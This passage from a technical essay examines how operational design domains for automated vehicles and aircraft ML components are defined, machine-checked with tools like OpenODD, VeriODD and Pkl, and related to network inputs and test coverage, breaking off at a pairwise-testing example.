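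The two definitions stop being equivalent when the taxonomy grows. If its editors add a fourth road type, streets with tram tracks, the restrictive definition still selects one combination, but the permissive one now selects two because nobody has excluded tram streets. The shuttle's ODD has expanded without anyone at the manufacturer editing the file. ASAM makes the same point with rain. If the taxonomy ends at "thunder storm" and someone later adds "cloud burst", a permissive ODD admits cloudbursts unless its author excludes them by name. A permissive ODD should therefore state which version of the taxonomy it uses, and the test team has to review the ODD again after every taxonomy update.

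A condition that appears in no taxonomy, such as the mirrored shop front on the shuttle's route, is harder to classify. It is inside the domain under a permissive definition, since nothing excludes it, but outside under a restrictive one, since nothing names it. The MUSICC project, a British scenario catalogue that ASAM quotes, considers this exclusion an advantage of restrictive definitions. The exclusion also fits SAE's definition of an ODD, because a manufacturer is unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for something it did not foresee.

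But the same argument applies to everything else in the street that the ODD doesn't list, including the red door, the hanging basket and the man carrying a ladder. If one unlisted feature is enough to put a street outside a restrictive ODD, then no real street is inside one, and the shuttle can't operate on any street.

Someone has to decide which features matter for driving, even if any sensible person would read the ODD as covering only those. Before the shuttle brakes for a reflection, nobody knows that the mirror matters and the hanging basket does not. Two competent engineers could disagree about it, and the written ODD would not settle the question. After an accident, the manufacturer and an injured passenger would also have reasons to disagree. The manufacturer could argue that the shuttle was outside its ODD because the ODD did not list the mirror, and the passenger could argue that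 the ODD includes buildings and a shop is a building.

A program avoids the dispute, but only because it does not check for the mirror. ASAM places an element that is missing from both the ODD and the taxonomy outside the scope of the ODD in either mode. But the mirror does not change any listed attribute, so a program that checks the street will return "inside" in both modes. In effect, every machine-checked ODD is permissive about whatever its taxonomy leaves out, even if it is labelled restrictive. Shakeri states this assumption openly.

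### Two default rules

Two ISO rules admit conditions that a domain description doesn't name. Under one of them, listing "rainfall" alone includes a cloudburst. That rule covers only sub-attributes already in the taxonomy, so it doesn't help the injured passenger with the mirror.

The other rule is that if an ODD names a zone, such as a port or a fenced-off district on a map, everything inside it is part of the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it. This is convenient for a shuttle on a fixed route, because nobody has to list every junction. The rule also makes that part of the definition permissive, even if the author chose the restrictive mode for the rest.

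Suppose the shuttle's ODD names the town centre as a zone and allows rainfall of up to 10 mm/h, but doesn't mention fog. A restrictive reading excludes fog, but the zone rule admits it if fog in the town centre counts as "inside the zone". It might count, because ISO describes zones as areas that may have specific environmental conditions. An author who notices the ambiguity can resolve it by adding a line about fog.

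Zones also change. If the council opens an underground car park or lets a market spread across the square, the new car park or stalls are in the zone from the first day. ISO also lists "dynamic" zones, such as mobile roadworks, where the location changes as well as the contents. In all these cases, the wording of the ODD stays the same but the set of streets and obstacles it covers changes, and the test results apply only to the old set.

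### ASAM OpenODD

A computer needs a stricter format than the one in clause 12. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of *ASAM OpenODD* on 3 April 2025. About twenty organisations worked on it, including Bosch, Volkswagen, the University of Warwick and the Met Office, Britain's weather service. Its core is a data model that defines what a taxonomy, an attribute and a rule are and how they connect. OpenODD does not prescribe one file format, so an author can write the same ODD in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), as a spreadsheet, or in the language that ASAM already uses for test scenarios.

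A council official can edit the rules in a spreadsheet and an engineer can load the same rules into a simulator, with a program translating between the two. If the translation is correct, this rules out the Capri mistake, where a person typed out the ODD twice and omitted a limit in the process. The model also covers target and current operational domains, so a town's requirements, a vehicle's ODD and current conditions can all use the same attributes.

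ASAM's concept paper explains what an ODD means by comparing it to the condition in a database query. The query runs on a table with one row for every possible situation, and the rows it returns are the situations inside the ODD. The condition is either true or false for each situation. The paper also shows how to combine ODDs with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "the table version and not the text version" returns situations on which the two documents disagree.

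One of ASAM's worked examples compares a city's requirements with a vehicle's ODD. The city's requirements include dense traffic, fog and snow, and exclude only lorries, so they also cover cyclists. The vehicle's ODD leaves out all four, and ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself in that city. A program comparing the files would also find a difference in speed, which goes up to 60 km/h for the city and 50 km/h for the vehicle. ASAM explains that this difference is harmless because the city's figure is how fast other traffic may move, while the vehicle's is its own top speed. The example gives both figures the same name, so a person has to notice that they measure different things.

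Volkswagen is among the first to use the format at scale. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports a talk by Andreas Richter, who manages ODDs at Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division. The division is testing driverless ID Buzz vans in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. Its software validates the taxonomy and modules of each ODD, handles several languages, and passes the result to the teams that write requirements and test scenarios. Richter called the ODD a "single point of knowledge" for manufacturers and authorities. The format was originally meant for scenario testing, but Volkswagen now also needs the ODD definition for approval and operation.

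Richter also said that people in the industry still confuse an ODD with a taxonomy, a service area or a scenario. According to Iggulden, other speakers blamed incompatibility between tools on inconsistent interpretations of ASAM's specifications, though they were talking about the whole family of standards and not OpenODD in particular.

### A snow-covered parking lot, step by step

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that checks a situation against an ODD automatically. Their example is an industrial parking assistant. Its ODD is a short YAML file with three modules:

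- The supported conditions are a parking lot longer than 12 metres and on a curve.
- The unsupported conditions are a surface that is a puddle or snow-covered, together with a location on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane.
- The top-level module requires the supported conditions and excludes the unsupported ones.

The tool first translates this file into logic. With *L* for the length in metres, *C* for "on a curve", *S* for the surface and *P* for the location, the top-level rule is

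(*L* > 12 ∧ *C*) ∧ ¬[(*S* = puddle ∨ *S* = snow) ∧ (*P* = shoulder ∨ *P* = partly in lane)]

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A second YAML file describes the situation around the vehicle, and the tool turns each of its lines into a statement of fact.

| Part of the rule | Measured situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 12 m | 13 m | True |
| On a curve | Yes | True |
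| Surface is a puddle or snow-covered | Snow-covered | True |
| Location is the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane | Shoulder | True |

The supported module is true, but the unsupported module is also true, so its negation is false and the two conditions joined by "and" are false. The tool passes the rule and the measured facts to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of formulas true together. If Z3 finds such values, it returns SAT, for "satisfiable". Here the rule and the facts cannot all be true, so it returns UNSAT, and the parking lot is outside the ODD.

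The user chooses which module to check. Rafie and colleagues note that if the user selects only the supported conditions, the solver returns SAT for the same snowy shoulder. Such a partial check helps find which part of a rule failed, but relying on it in a moving vehicle would be a bad mistake.

The formula shows that snow alone does not put a parking lot outside the ODD. The exclusion applies only when snow or a puddle is combined with a bad location, so a snow-covered lot well away from the road is inside. This is apparently intentional, but an engineer who skims the YAML and reads the four unsupported values as four separate bans would plan the wrong tests.

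Rafie and colleagues tested the translation with 145 unit tests, each of which compares the tool's output with the output they expected. They also timed the tool on between 10 and 5000 situations, using the small parking ODD and one with 1000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They report that the tool also worked on confidential material from carmakers, but outsiders can't check this. The tool does not yet fully match OpenODD's YAML format.

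The timing result is encouraging but not very surprising, because the solver has nothing to search for when every value is known. It only has to put the values into the formula, which a few ordinary "if" statements could also do. A solver is more useful before the vehicle drives, when the values are not yet known.

### What the solver settles

The tool can also check an ODD without a situation. If the solver returns UNSAT, the rules contradict each other and no situation can fall inside the ODD. For example, one engineer might restrict the shuttle to streets with a limit of 30 km/h, while another, working on a different module, requires a limit of at least 50 km/h. The solver will find this contradiction even in a definition with hundreds of lines, where people may miss it.

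The same method can compare two versions of one ODD. If someone replaced "small depths" in the Capri table with "up to 5 cm", an engineer could use the solver to find a situation that satisfies the text version but not the table, such as one with 30 cm of standing water. This check would have caught the lost limit in seconds, and it is probably the best argument for writing an ODD in logic.

The curve limit, "radius below 0.002 metres", would pass the consistency check, because a radius of 1 mm satisfies it and the solver would return SAT. The check would also pass the imaginary motorway system's exclusion of roads with a barrier on the edge, which leaves hardly any British motorways if the barrier along the central reservation counts. A consistent ODD can still contain no real roads, and detecting this requires comparing it with a map.

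The result for a particular situation depends on the input values. In the parking example, the ODD file has "12 m" but the situation file has only "13", and the translation turns both into whole numbers without units. If the supplier of the sensor software had reported the length in feet, the lot would be only about 4 metres long but would still pass the length check. ASAM's requirements for OpenODD include compulsory units, which would prevent this error if the situation file had them too.

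A missing value is more dangerous than a wrong unit. Suppose a lot is 13 metres long, on a curve and on the shoulder, and covered in snow, but the camera can't classify the surface, so the situation file has no line for it. The solver can then assign any surface that makes the formula true. It assigns a dry one and returns SAT, which means only that the lot would be inside the ODD for some surface. To be safe, the engineer has to add one "not" to the file, so that the solver checks whether any possible surface would put the lot outside the ODD. That check also returns SAT, so the vehicle should not park there until it has more information.

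So the second premise holds under fairly strict but achievable conditions. Two people, or a person and a program, will agree on whether a street is inside the ODD if the ODD has numbers and units, if they use the same version of the taxonomy, and if they start from the same complete list of attribute values. The logic can't ensure that those values are true. If the camera classifies a film of ice as "wet", the solver will return a correct answer about a wet road. How a vehicle obtains the values on the road is a separate problem, and ISO's standard doesn't cover monitoring them.

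### Catching errors while the author types

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) addresses an earlier stage, writing the ODD. It uses Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files, to turn the ISO 34503 taxonomy into templates in which each attribute has a type and, where appropriate, a permitted range. In the paper's example, the template caps speed limits at 30 km/h, and entering 31 makes Pkl report the faulty line instead of producing the file. The direction of travel has no default, so the ODD's author must choose left or right. The finished file marks every lane type "true" or "false", including types the author may not have considered, so a reviewer can see which value each unmentioned type received.

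A range check of this kind would have rejected the 2 mm curve if whoever wrote the template had thought to require a radius of at least a few metres. Default values save typing, but each one is a decision about the ODD that someone made before the ODD's author started work. Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive definition. By their own assessment, their version only partly meets their criteria for readability, managing safety requirements, and support for running tests. They leave checking a moving vehicle against the ODD for future work, so Pkl and VeriODD complement each other more than they compete.

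### Sharp limits for gradual conditions

All these tools return yes or no, but rain, fog and dusk develop gradually. With a limit of 10 mm/h, rain of 9.9 mm/h is inside the ODD and 10.1 mm/h is outside, although no camera could tell them apart.

ASAM still requires a sharp boundary. Its language must classify every "uncertain" or "fuzzy" situation as inside or outside the domain, though authors may also attach probabilities. The main reason is that a vehicle must either drive on or begin a fallback. Testing is another reason. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) adapt OpenODD's concepts to farm machinery. They point out that defined boundaries make it possible to measure test coverage reliably. Without them, it can be unclear whether a test lies inside the domain and so counts toward coverage.

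*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that uncertainty is inherent in how engineers formulate ODD boundaries, because they have to judge in advance which situations the system will meet and what risk is acceptable. Stating a boundary as a precise number can hide that judgement. The paper concludes that vehicles need monitoring because the boundaries are uncertain, but it does not suggest that engineers give up on them.

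The two positions are compatible. A sharp limit works as a decision rule, as a speed limit does, but it misleads when someone treats it as a fact about the network, as if detection were reliable at 9.9 mm/h and hopeless at 10.1. Even a boundary fitted to data, with a score that falls off gradually, needs a cut-off before a vehicle can act on it.

A limit with no time allowance also causes problems. Suppose ISO's system, with its limits of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, is driving at 60 km/h when rain starts. It immediately leaves its ODD. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes almost three seconds to slow to 40 km/h and re-enter the ODD. It should not have to stop at the roadside for such a brief exit. ISO provides two remedies: an ODD can include a time allowance, and a system near its boundary can switch to a lower-performance mode instead of stopping. An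 author could also write several steps, with a lower speed for each heavier band of rain. Each step would still be a sharp limit, but crossing one would require a smaller change in speed.

Measurement error also affects the limit. Suppose the shuttle's rain sensor can be wrong by 20% in either direction, so that when it reads 10 mm/h, the true intensity is between 8 and 12 mm/h. If the shuttle may drive at any reading up to 10 mm/h, it could drive in rain of 12 mm/h, which is outside its written ODD. The manufacturer can lower the cutoff reading to about 8.3 mm/h, where the true intensity is at most 10 mm/h, or keep the cutoff and test the pedestrian detector in heavier rain than the ODD allows.

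## From operating conditions to the inputs a network receives

The third premise is that a boundary on operating conditions determines which inputs a network can receive. A program can check whether a list of attribute values is inside an ODD, but a pedestrian detector receives an image instead, which depends on everything in front of the camera and on the camera itself.

### Two functions of the same street

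Let *w* be the complete state of the world around the vehicle at one moment, down to the position of every leaf and the dirt on the lens. The attributes *a*(*w*) are the values that an ODD lists, such as "town street, no snowfall, rain at 4 mm/h, daylight". The sensor reading *s*(*w*) is the image that the camera produces. If *D* is the set of attribute values inside the ODD, the network has to handle the inputs

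X_D = { *s*(*w*) : *a*(*w*) ∈ *D* }

The network's input set for an ODD contains every image the camera could produce in a possible world whose attributes are inside the ODD. This definition is exact, but nobody can write the set down, because no formula gives the image *s*(*w*) from the attributes *a*(*w*). An engineer would have to go through every possible world inside the ODD and work out the image for each. A simulator can do this for the worlds its designers modelled, but not for those they did not think of.

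Checking a single image against the definition is also hard. A photograph taken inside the ODD belongs to X_D, but to show that an image does not belong, someone would have to rule out every world inside the ODD that might have produced it. With the earlier following-distance function, the tester could reject a speed of 131 km/h just by comparing it with the limit of 130.

The attributes in an ODD determine little about the pixels a network receives, because there are far fewer combinations of attributes than possible images. Many image networks take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^362,500 possible images. Suppose the ODD has six attributes: three road types, five bands of rain, three of light, three of traffic density, and a yes or no each for snowfall and fog. These have 540 combinations, so ten bits are enough to identify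 one, compared with 1.2 million bits for the image.

Most of the possible images are random noise, but even if only one in 10^300,000 could come from a real street, each combination of attributes would still have about 10^62,497 images on average. By comparison, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second continuously for twenty years takes about 19 billion.

### One set of attributes, many images

The town shuttle passes the station at noon in dry weather and light traffic as a woman in a yellow jacket waits to cross. A minute later, a man in a black coat stands at the same spot in front of a dark doorway. All six attributes have the same values in both scenes, yet the network may detect the woman and miss the man. A successful test under one combination of attribute values is therefore evidence about only some of the images with those values, and the ODD does not specify which ones.

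The mapping also fails in the other direction. Suppose two streets in the town look alike, but one has a limit of 30 km/h and the other 50 km/h, and on both the sign is behind the camera. The shuttle's ODD includes only the slower street. In the notation above, there are two worlds with

*s*(*w*₁) = *s*(*w*₂), *a*(*w*₁) ∈ *D*, *a*(*w*₂) ∉ *D*

Photographs of two streets, one inside the ODD and one outside, can be so similar that no program could tell which is which, even though they would never match in every pixel. Such an image belongs to both X_D and the set of images from outside the ODD, so the two sets overlap. To sort unlabelled images into "inside" and "outside", a test team therefore needs a record of where and when each one was taken.

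This overlap is harmless for a pedestrian detector, because a person 20 metres ahead is a pedestrian under either speed limit. An overlap does harm when the right answers differ. For example, a bus shelter may have a life-size photograph of a man behind its glass, or an actual man. If the two images match, a network that gives one answer per image has to be wrong about one of them, however well the team trained it. More training images can help with the man in the black coat, but the bus shelter requires another source of information, such as a lidar, which measures whether the surface is flat.

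### Allocating a domain to a component

Aircraft engineers routinely describe the conditions in which a product must work, then pass parts of that description down to its components. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this practice to learned components. It defines an operational domain as a specification of all foreseeable conditions in which the product should fulfil its missions, and an operational design domain (ODD) as the part of that domain that engineers allocate to one layer of the design. An aircraft therefore has many ODDs, whereas under SAE's J3016 each driving feature has exactly one.

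The two layers that matter most here are the machine-learning constituent and the trained model inside it. A constituent is the smallest unit that system engineers deal with, and contains one or more models together with the processing before and after them. In the shuttle, it might consist of the pedestrian network, the code that shrinks each camera image to 224 × 224 pixels, and the code that discards implausible detections. The constituent and the model have separate ODDs. The model's is often smaller, in which case the rest of the constituent has to keep inputs outside that ODD from reaching the model. Engineers can also make a component's ODD larger than the system's domain to leave a margin.

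Kaakai and colleagues describe a domain by parameters, each with a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution of how often its values occur. Environmental parameters for an optical sensor include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, belong to the product itself. System health parameters cover whether the component must also cope with wear, a failed sensor or a damaged part.

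Adding system health and image measures brings the description closer to what the network receives. System health can cover a dirty lens, which PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 leave out of the ODD, and a program can compute brightness and contrast from the pixels alone. But limits on these measures still admit far too many images. For example, randomly shuffling the pixels of a street photograph turns it into static without changing its brightness or overall contrast.

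### Take-off in two numbers

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their approach with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should be able to fly, with speed given as a Mach number (true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). Engineers allocate the take-off part of the envelope to a learned constituent, whose ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model's ODD, however, starts at 0 feet because there is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on.

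Amsterdam's main airport is about 3 metres below sea level, so a take-off there is inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's. The model must not receive that input, but the constituent must still handle it, for example by switching to a conventional function.

In this example the attributes are also the inputs. An engineer can draw X_D as a shape on graph paper and check any pair of numbers against it. Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data a component may meet into categories:

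| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | Parameters at their limits together, as the function intends | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft, for the model |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that cannot reasonably occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
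| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft, for the model |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if the ODD had listed a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air |

A data point's category depends on the layer. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent. (The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case as well. The examples all have two.)

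The categories are useful because they lead to different engineering work. An outlier may show that the ODD is too small. Heavy cargo aircraft, for instance, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to leave them out or they missed a requirement. Comparing two independent altitude measurements may expose the error in an inlier. Novelty is the hardest category to deal with and bears most directly on the third premise.

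The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number in warm air. In the example, the aircraft should count as flying at Mach 0.3, but the model receives 0.225 and responds to that value. That input is well inside the ODD, which has no parameter for temperature. The example exaggerates a real effect, since the air at 14,000 feet would have to be at about 190 °C for temperature alone to cause that difference. On a day 30 °C warmer than standard, Mach 0.3 would fall only to about 0.28. As in the bus shelter example, two situations produce the same input but require different responses, although the input here is two numbers instead of 150,528.

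The mirrored shop front on the shuttle's route is also novelty data. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty data during operation. They reason that if it could, the engineers would have made the relevant feature a parameter, and the data would no longer be novelty. This reasoning goes slightly too far, because a sensor can record something that nobody thought to include in the ODD. They accept that the effects are sometimes detectable, if the model's response falls outside a permitted range. Otherwise, they recommend identifying the parameters thoroughly during development, so the third premise depends on the first. If the list of conditions is incomplete, even a boundary drawn directly on the inputs admits some inputs that the component cannot handle.

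Kaakai and colleagues propose the scheme as a basis for an aviation standard. Practitioners were applying it to collision avoidance and to the spacing of aircraft on approach, but the paper reports no results from those trials. It also does not settle whether the categories cover an ODD completely.

### From a landing path to a picture of a runway

Translating operating conditions into network inputs is much harder for images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their ODD limits the aircraft's position and attitude to a cone. The distance along the approach must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, the vertical path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the pitch between 8 degrees nose-down and level, with similar limits for the sideways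 angle, roll and yaw. The runway must also have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain, and the aircraft must not be in the cone of any other runway.

Geometry determines where a runway appears in the image and how large it looks, so an engineer can convert the cone's limits into limits on the runway's position and size in the image. For example, a runway 45 metres wide looks about half a degree wide from 3 nautical miles away and 17 degrees wide from 0.08 nautical miles. No such calculation exists for the colour of the tarmac, the fields around the runway or a lorry parked beside it.

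Dario and colleagues checked a public collection of landing images, LARD, against their ODD. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images, or 64%, were inside the cone, and they removed the rest before training. Without this check, they would have trained on more than four thousand images from outside the ODD, and the mismatch would not have been obvious from the pictures.

They could make this check only because every image came with a record of the aircraft's position and attitude. The records contained nothing about weather, so the check did not cover that part of the ODD. For a later experiment, the team applied five kinds of damage (extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise) to 2,212 test images, at three strengths each. The records stayed the same, so a check of position and attitude gave the same result for a clear image and its foggy copy.

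The written ODD excludes fog, so the foggy copy is outside it, but the program that checks the ODD counts the copy as inside. The ODD does not mention random noise. Noise comes from the camera, so it changes *s*(*w*) while every listed attribute stays the same. A system health parameter of the kind that Kaakai and colleagues propose could set a limit on this noise.

Dario and colleagues draw the ODD as a region in the space of all images, containing those that comply with it. The drawing is helpful as long as the region's edge isn't taken literally, because they allow compliance to be decided from either the accompanying records or features of the image, and the two methods can disagree. For example, only the records distinguish a 30 km/h street from a 50 km/h street that looks the same. In the landing experiment, fog was visible in the image but missing from the records.

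### What aviation and car standards require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the ODD to the learned part rather than the vehicle. Its definition, as quoted by Dario and colleagues, is close to SAE's, but it assigns the ODD to an "AI/ML constituent" instead of a driving system or one of its features. The shuttle's pedestrian detector would thus have its own ODD, which somebody would have to derive from the shuttle's.

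In its 2024 concept paper, EASA lists the operational domain and the ODD among the novel concepts it developed for data-driven AI. Kaakai and colleagues argue that aviation has always documented operating conditions, and that the new part is the step from that description to the data for training a model. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's guidance is limited on this step, where system-level assumptions must be turned into evidence about a learned constituent. The paper says a key remaining challenge is to define the ODDs of the constituent and its networks so that each traces back to the system.

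EASA's rules for AI are not final. The agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. It took comments on the draft until 12 August.

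In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask an applicant for the boundaries of the system's intended operational domain, the uses it should not be put to, and evidence covering normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also suggests asking how the applicant selected the data and whether the data is representative. These questions are sensible, but an applicant could describe the boundaries in terms of altitude and weather and the data in terms of images, without showing how the two are connected.

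A joint industry committee on AI, set up in 2019 by SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, is writing the detailed method in its main document, ARP6983/ED-324. Slides from SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) define the machine-learning constituent much as Kaakai and colleagues do, as a "defined and bounded set" of models and the data processing they need. Ordinary system development applies down to this constituent, where a process designed for learning takes over.

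The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, which probably rules out any network that an automatic landing depends on. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

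For cars, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, which ISO published in December 2024. Kaakai and colleagues cited it while it was still under development, among automotive documents whose definitions of an ODD are consistent and emphasise safety. But they concluded that aviation could not simply adopt the automotive guidance, because aviation regulators work differently, assurance requirements are stricter, and new methods have to fit the standards that aircraft makers already use. They also describe the automotive approach as based on scenarios, while theirs starts from data. A carmaker that starts from scenarios still has to get from them to images.

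### Inside the ODD but unlike the training data

An input is in the ODD if it arises under conditions that engineers designed the component to handle. It is in-distribution if it resembles the component's training data. Inputs often meet both criteria because teams collect training data to match the ODD, but an input can meet either one without meeting the other.

A cloudburst at night may be inside the shuttle's ODD although the team has never filmed one, so its images are out-of-distribution. The discarded LARD images are the opposite case. A network trained on the whole collection would have found them perfectly familiar, although 36% of its training data came from outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets are independent in theory, and draw the training distribution inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting data that way. (A network can also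 fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones, so being in-distribution is no guarantee of a correct answer.)

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why a safety argument needs both ideas. Pai, who also worked on the data-centric paper, describes a model as a function *f* from an input space *X* to a set of responses, and the ODD as the description of *X* in the model's requirements. The probability that the model fails is

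Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(*x*) · Pr(*x*)

where the sum runs over all inputs, 1_f(*x*) is 1 if the model's response to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(*x*) is how often *x* occurs. The ODD determines which inputs are in the sum. The distribution determines how much each one counts.

Suppose the shuttle's network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of the test images were taken at night, the measured miss rate is 1.9%. In midwinter, when half of the service runs after dark, the rate rises to 5.5%, even though the network is the same and the ODD still includes both day and night.

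Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The network examines 12 successive images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The safety target is at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Pai treats the 12 images as independent and derives a requirement that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of images. At that rate, the chance of missing the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images is about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the target.

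But on a wet evening, the ground is wet in all 12 images. Suppose the network misses the sign in 5% of images when the ground is dry and 20% when it is wet, and a third of taxi operations take place on wet ground. The average miss rate is 10%, so the network meets the requirement for single images. On wet ground, however, the system fails to confirm about 39 signs in 10,000. Averaged over all weather, it fails on about 13 in 10,000, more than six times the target. This can happen even when every image is inside the ODD and the test set has the right share of wet images.

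Pai knows that successive images are not independent, and uses the coin-toss model only to set requirements. Pai says verification has to use realistic sequences, which would reveal the wet-weather problem. An ODD description meant to support such a calculation therefore has to state how often conditions occur and how long they last, as well as their ranges. Kaakai and colleagues allow for frequencies, but only for parameters that someone has listed.

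Pai also contends that failures caused by small disturbances in the input, which machine-learning researchers usually study separately as a lack of robustness, generally result from an inadequate definition of the ODD and its distribution. The argument is meant to make requirements stricter, since failures on abnormal inputs count against the model if the ODD includes those inputs. But a manufacturer could use the same argument to excuse any failure by blaming a badly written ODD. It is also hard to see how a better list of conditions would help when noise too faint for a person to notice changes the network's answer. Such noise leaves the operating conditions unchanged, so the sensible requirement is for the network to ignore it.

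### The specification objection

Engineers mostly use machine learning when nobody knows how to write the program by hand. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, gives recognising objects in images as an example and lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certification. EASA accepts that requirements may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour. Dario and colleagues apply the point to the ODD itself, saying that engineers usually use machine learning because no operational domain can be specified well.

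This leads to a dilemma for requirements-based testing. A complete account of the pedestrian detector's inputs and expected results would be an exact rule that determines from the pixels whether there is a person within 40 metres. The manufacturer could install that rule as the detector and would have no reason to train a network. But if the account is incomplete, the tests lack the basis they were supposed to have.

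An operational design domain (ODD) specifies where a function has to work and leaves open how it works. Engineers can therefore define an ODD without knowing how to perform the function themselves. For example, a satellite receiver and motion sensors can establish that an aircraft is inside the landing cone without finding a runway in any picture. A map and a rain gauge can likewise establish that the shuttle is within its operating conditions. The expected results can also be specified without a rule, because people can mark the pedestrians in a photograph without being able to explain how they recognise them.

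This reply works for attributes that something other than the network can measure, but it is weaker for those that require the same kind of perception as the task. If the shuttle's ODD limits the density of pedestrians, the vehicle has to count pedestrians to check whether it is inside the ODD, and it may well use the same network to do so. If that network misses half of a crowd, the count could fall within the limit even though the street is too crowded.

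The reply also applies only to a boundary on conditions. The objection still holds for a written boundary on images, because a rule that picked out exactly the images in X_D would have to recognise wet roads, roadworks and everything else in the ODD from pixels, which is at least as hard as finding pedestrians. Engineers can approximate such a boundary by learning it from data, with kernel functions or with detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, but those methods also make errors.

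So the third premise is false if it means that the ODD gives the test team a usable description of the network's inputs. The team can still sample from X_D without describing it, by filming streets whose attributes are inside *D*. This is enough to make the tests relevant, but it doesn't make the images representative, because their proportions depend on where and when the team films. A team that films on weekday mornings will collect thousands of valid images but hardly any of people leaving a pub at midnight, although the shuttle's ODD includes both.

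## How much of a domain a set of tests can cover

The fourth premise is that a feasible number of tests can cover a domain well enough to support a claim about its untested inputs. ISO's ODD standard requires part of the work behind such a claim, which is to compare all the test scenarios with the ODD definition and see how much of it they cover. For the town shuttle, the recommended tests could be a trip in the rain (inside the boundary), a trip on which snow begins to fall (across it), and an attempt to set off when it is already snowing (outside it).

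The clause that requires this comparison specifies neither a measure of coverage nor a minimum, so the team has to choose both. The choice of measure matters because the same tests can cover all of an ODD by one measure and almost none of it by another.

### Pairs instead of full combinations

Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes with four permitted values each, such as four levels of rain. Choosing one value for every attribute gives 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. At one test a second, running them all would take about 35,000 years.

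Combinatorial testing, an established method for conventional software, covers combinations of a few attributes at a time. In pairwise testing, every pair of values from two different attributes must occur in at least one test. With 20 attributes of four values each, there are 190 pairs of attributes and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values for each, or 3,040 pairs of values in total. Testers can also cover groups of three or more attributes, and the general term is *k*-way coverage.

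| Attributes taken together | Ways to choose them | Value combinations for each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 190 | 16 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 64 | 72,960 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 256 | 1,240,320 |
| 20 | 1 | 4^20 | about 1.1 trillion |

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than there are pairs, because each test sets all 20 attributes and so covers 190 pairs at once. At least 16 tests are necessary, since any two attributes have 16 pairs of values, and a known construction uses 32. Those 32 tests cover every pair, but only about three in every 100 billion full combinations.

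A smaller case shows what gets lost. With three attributes of two values each, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Rain | Light | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Day | No |
| 2 | No | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Day | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Night | No |

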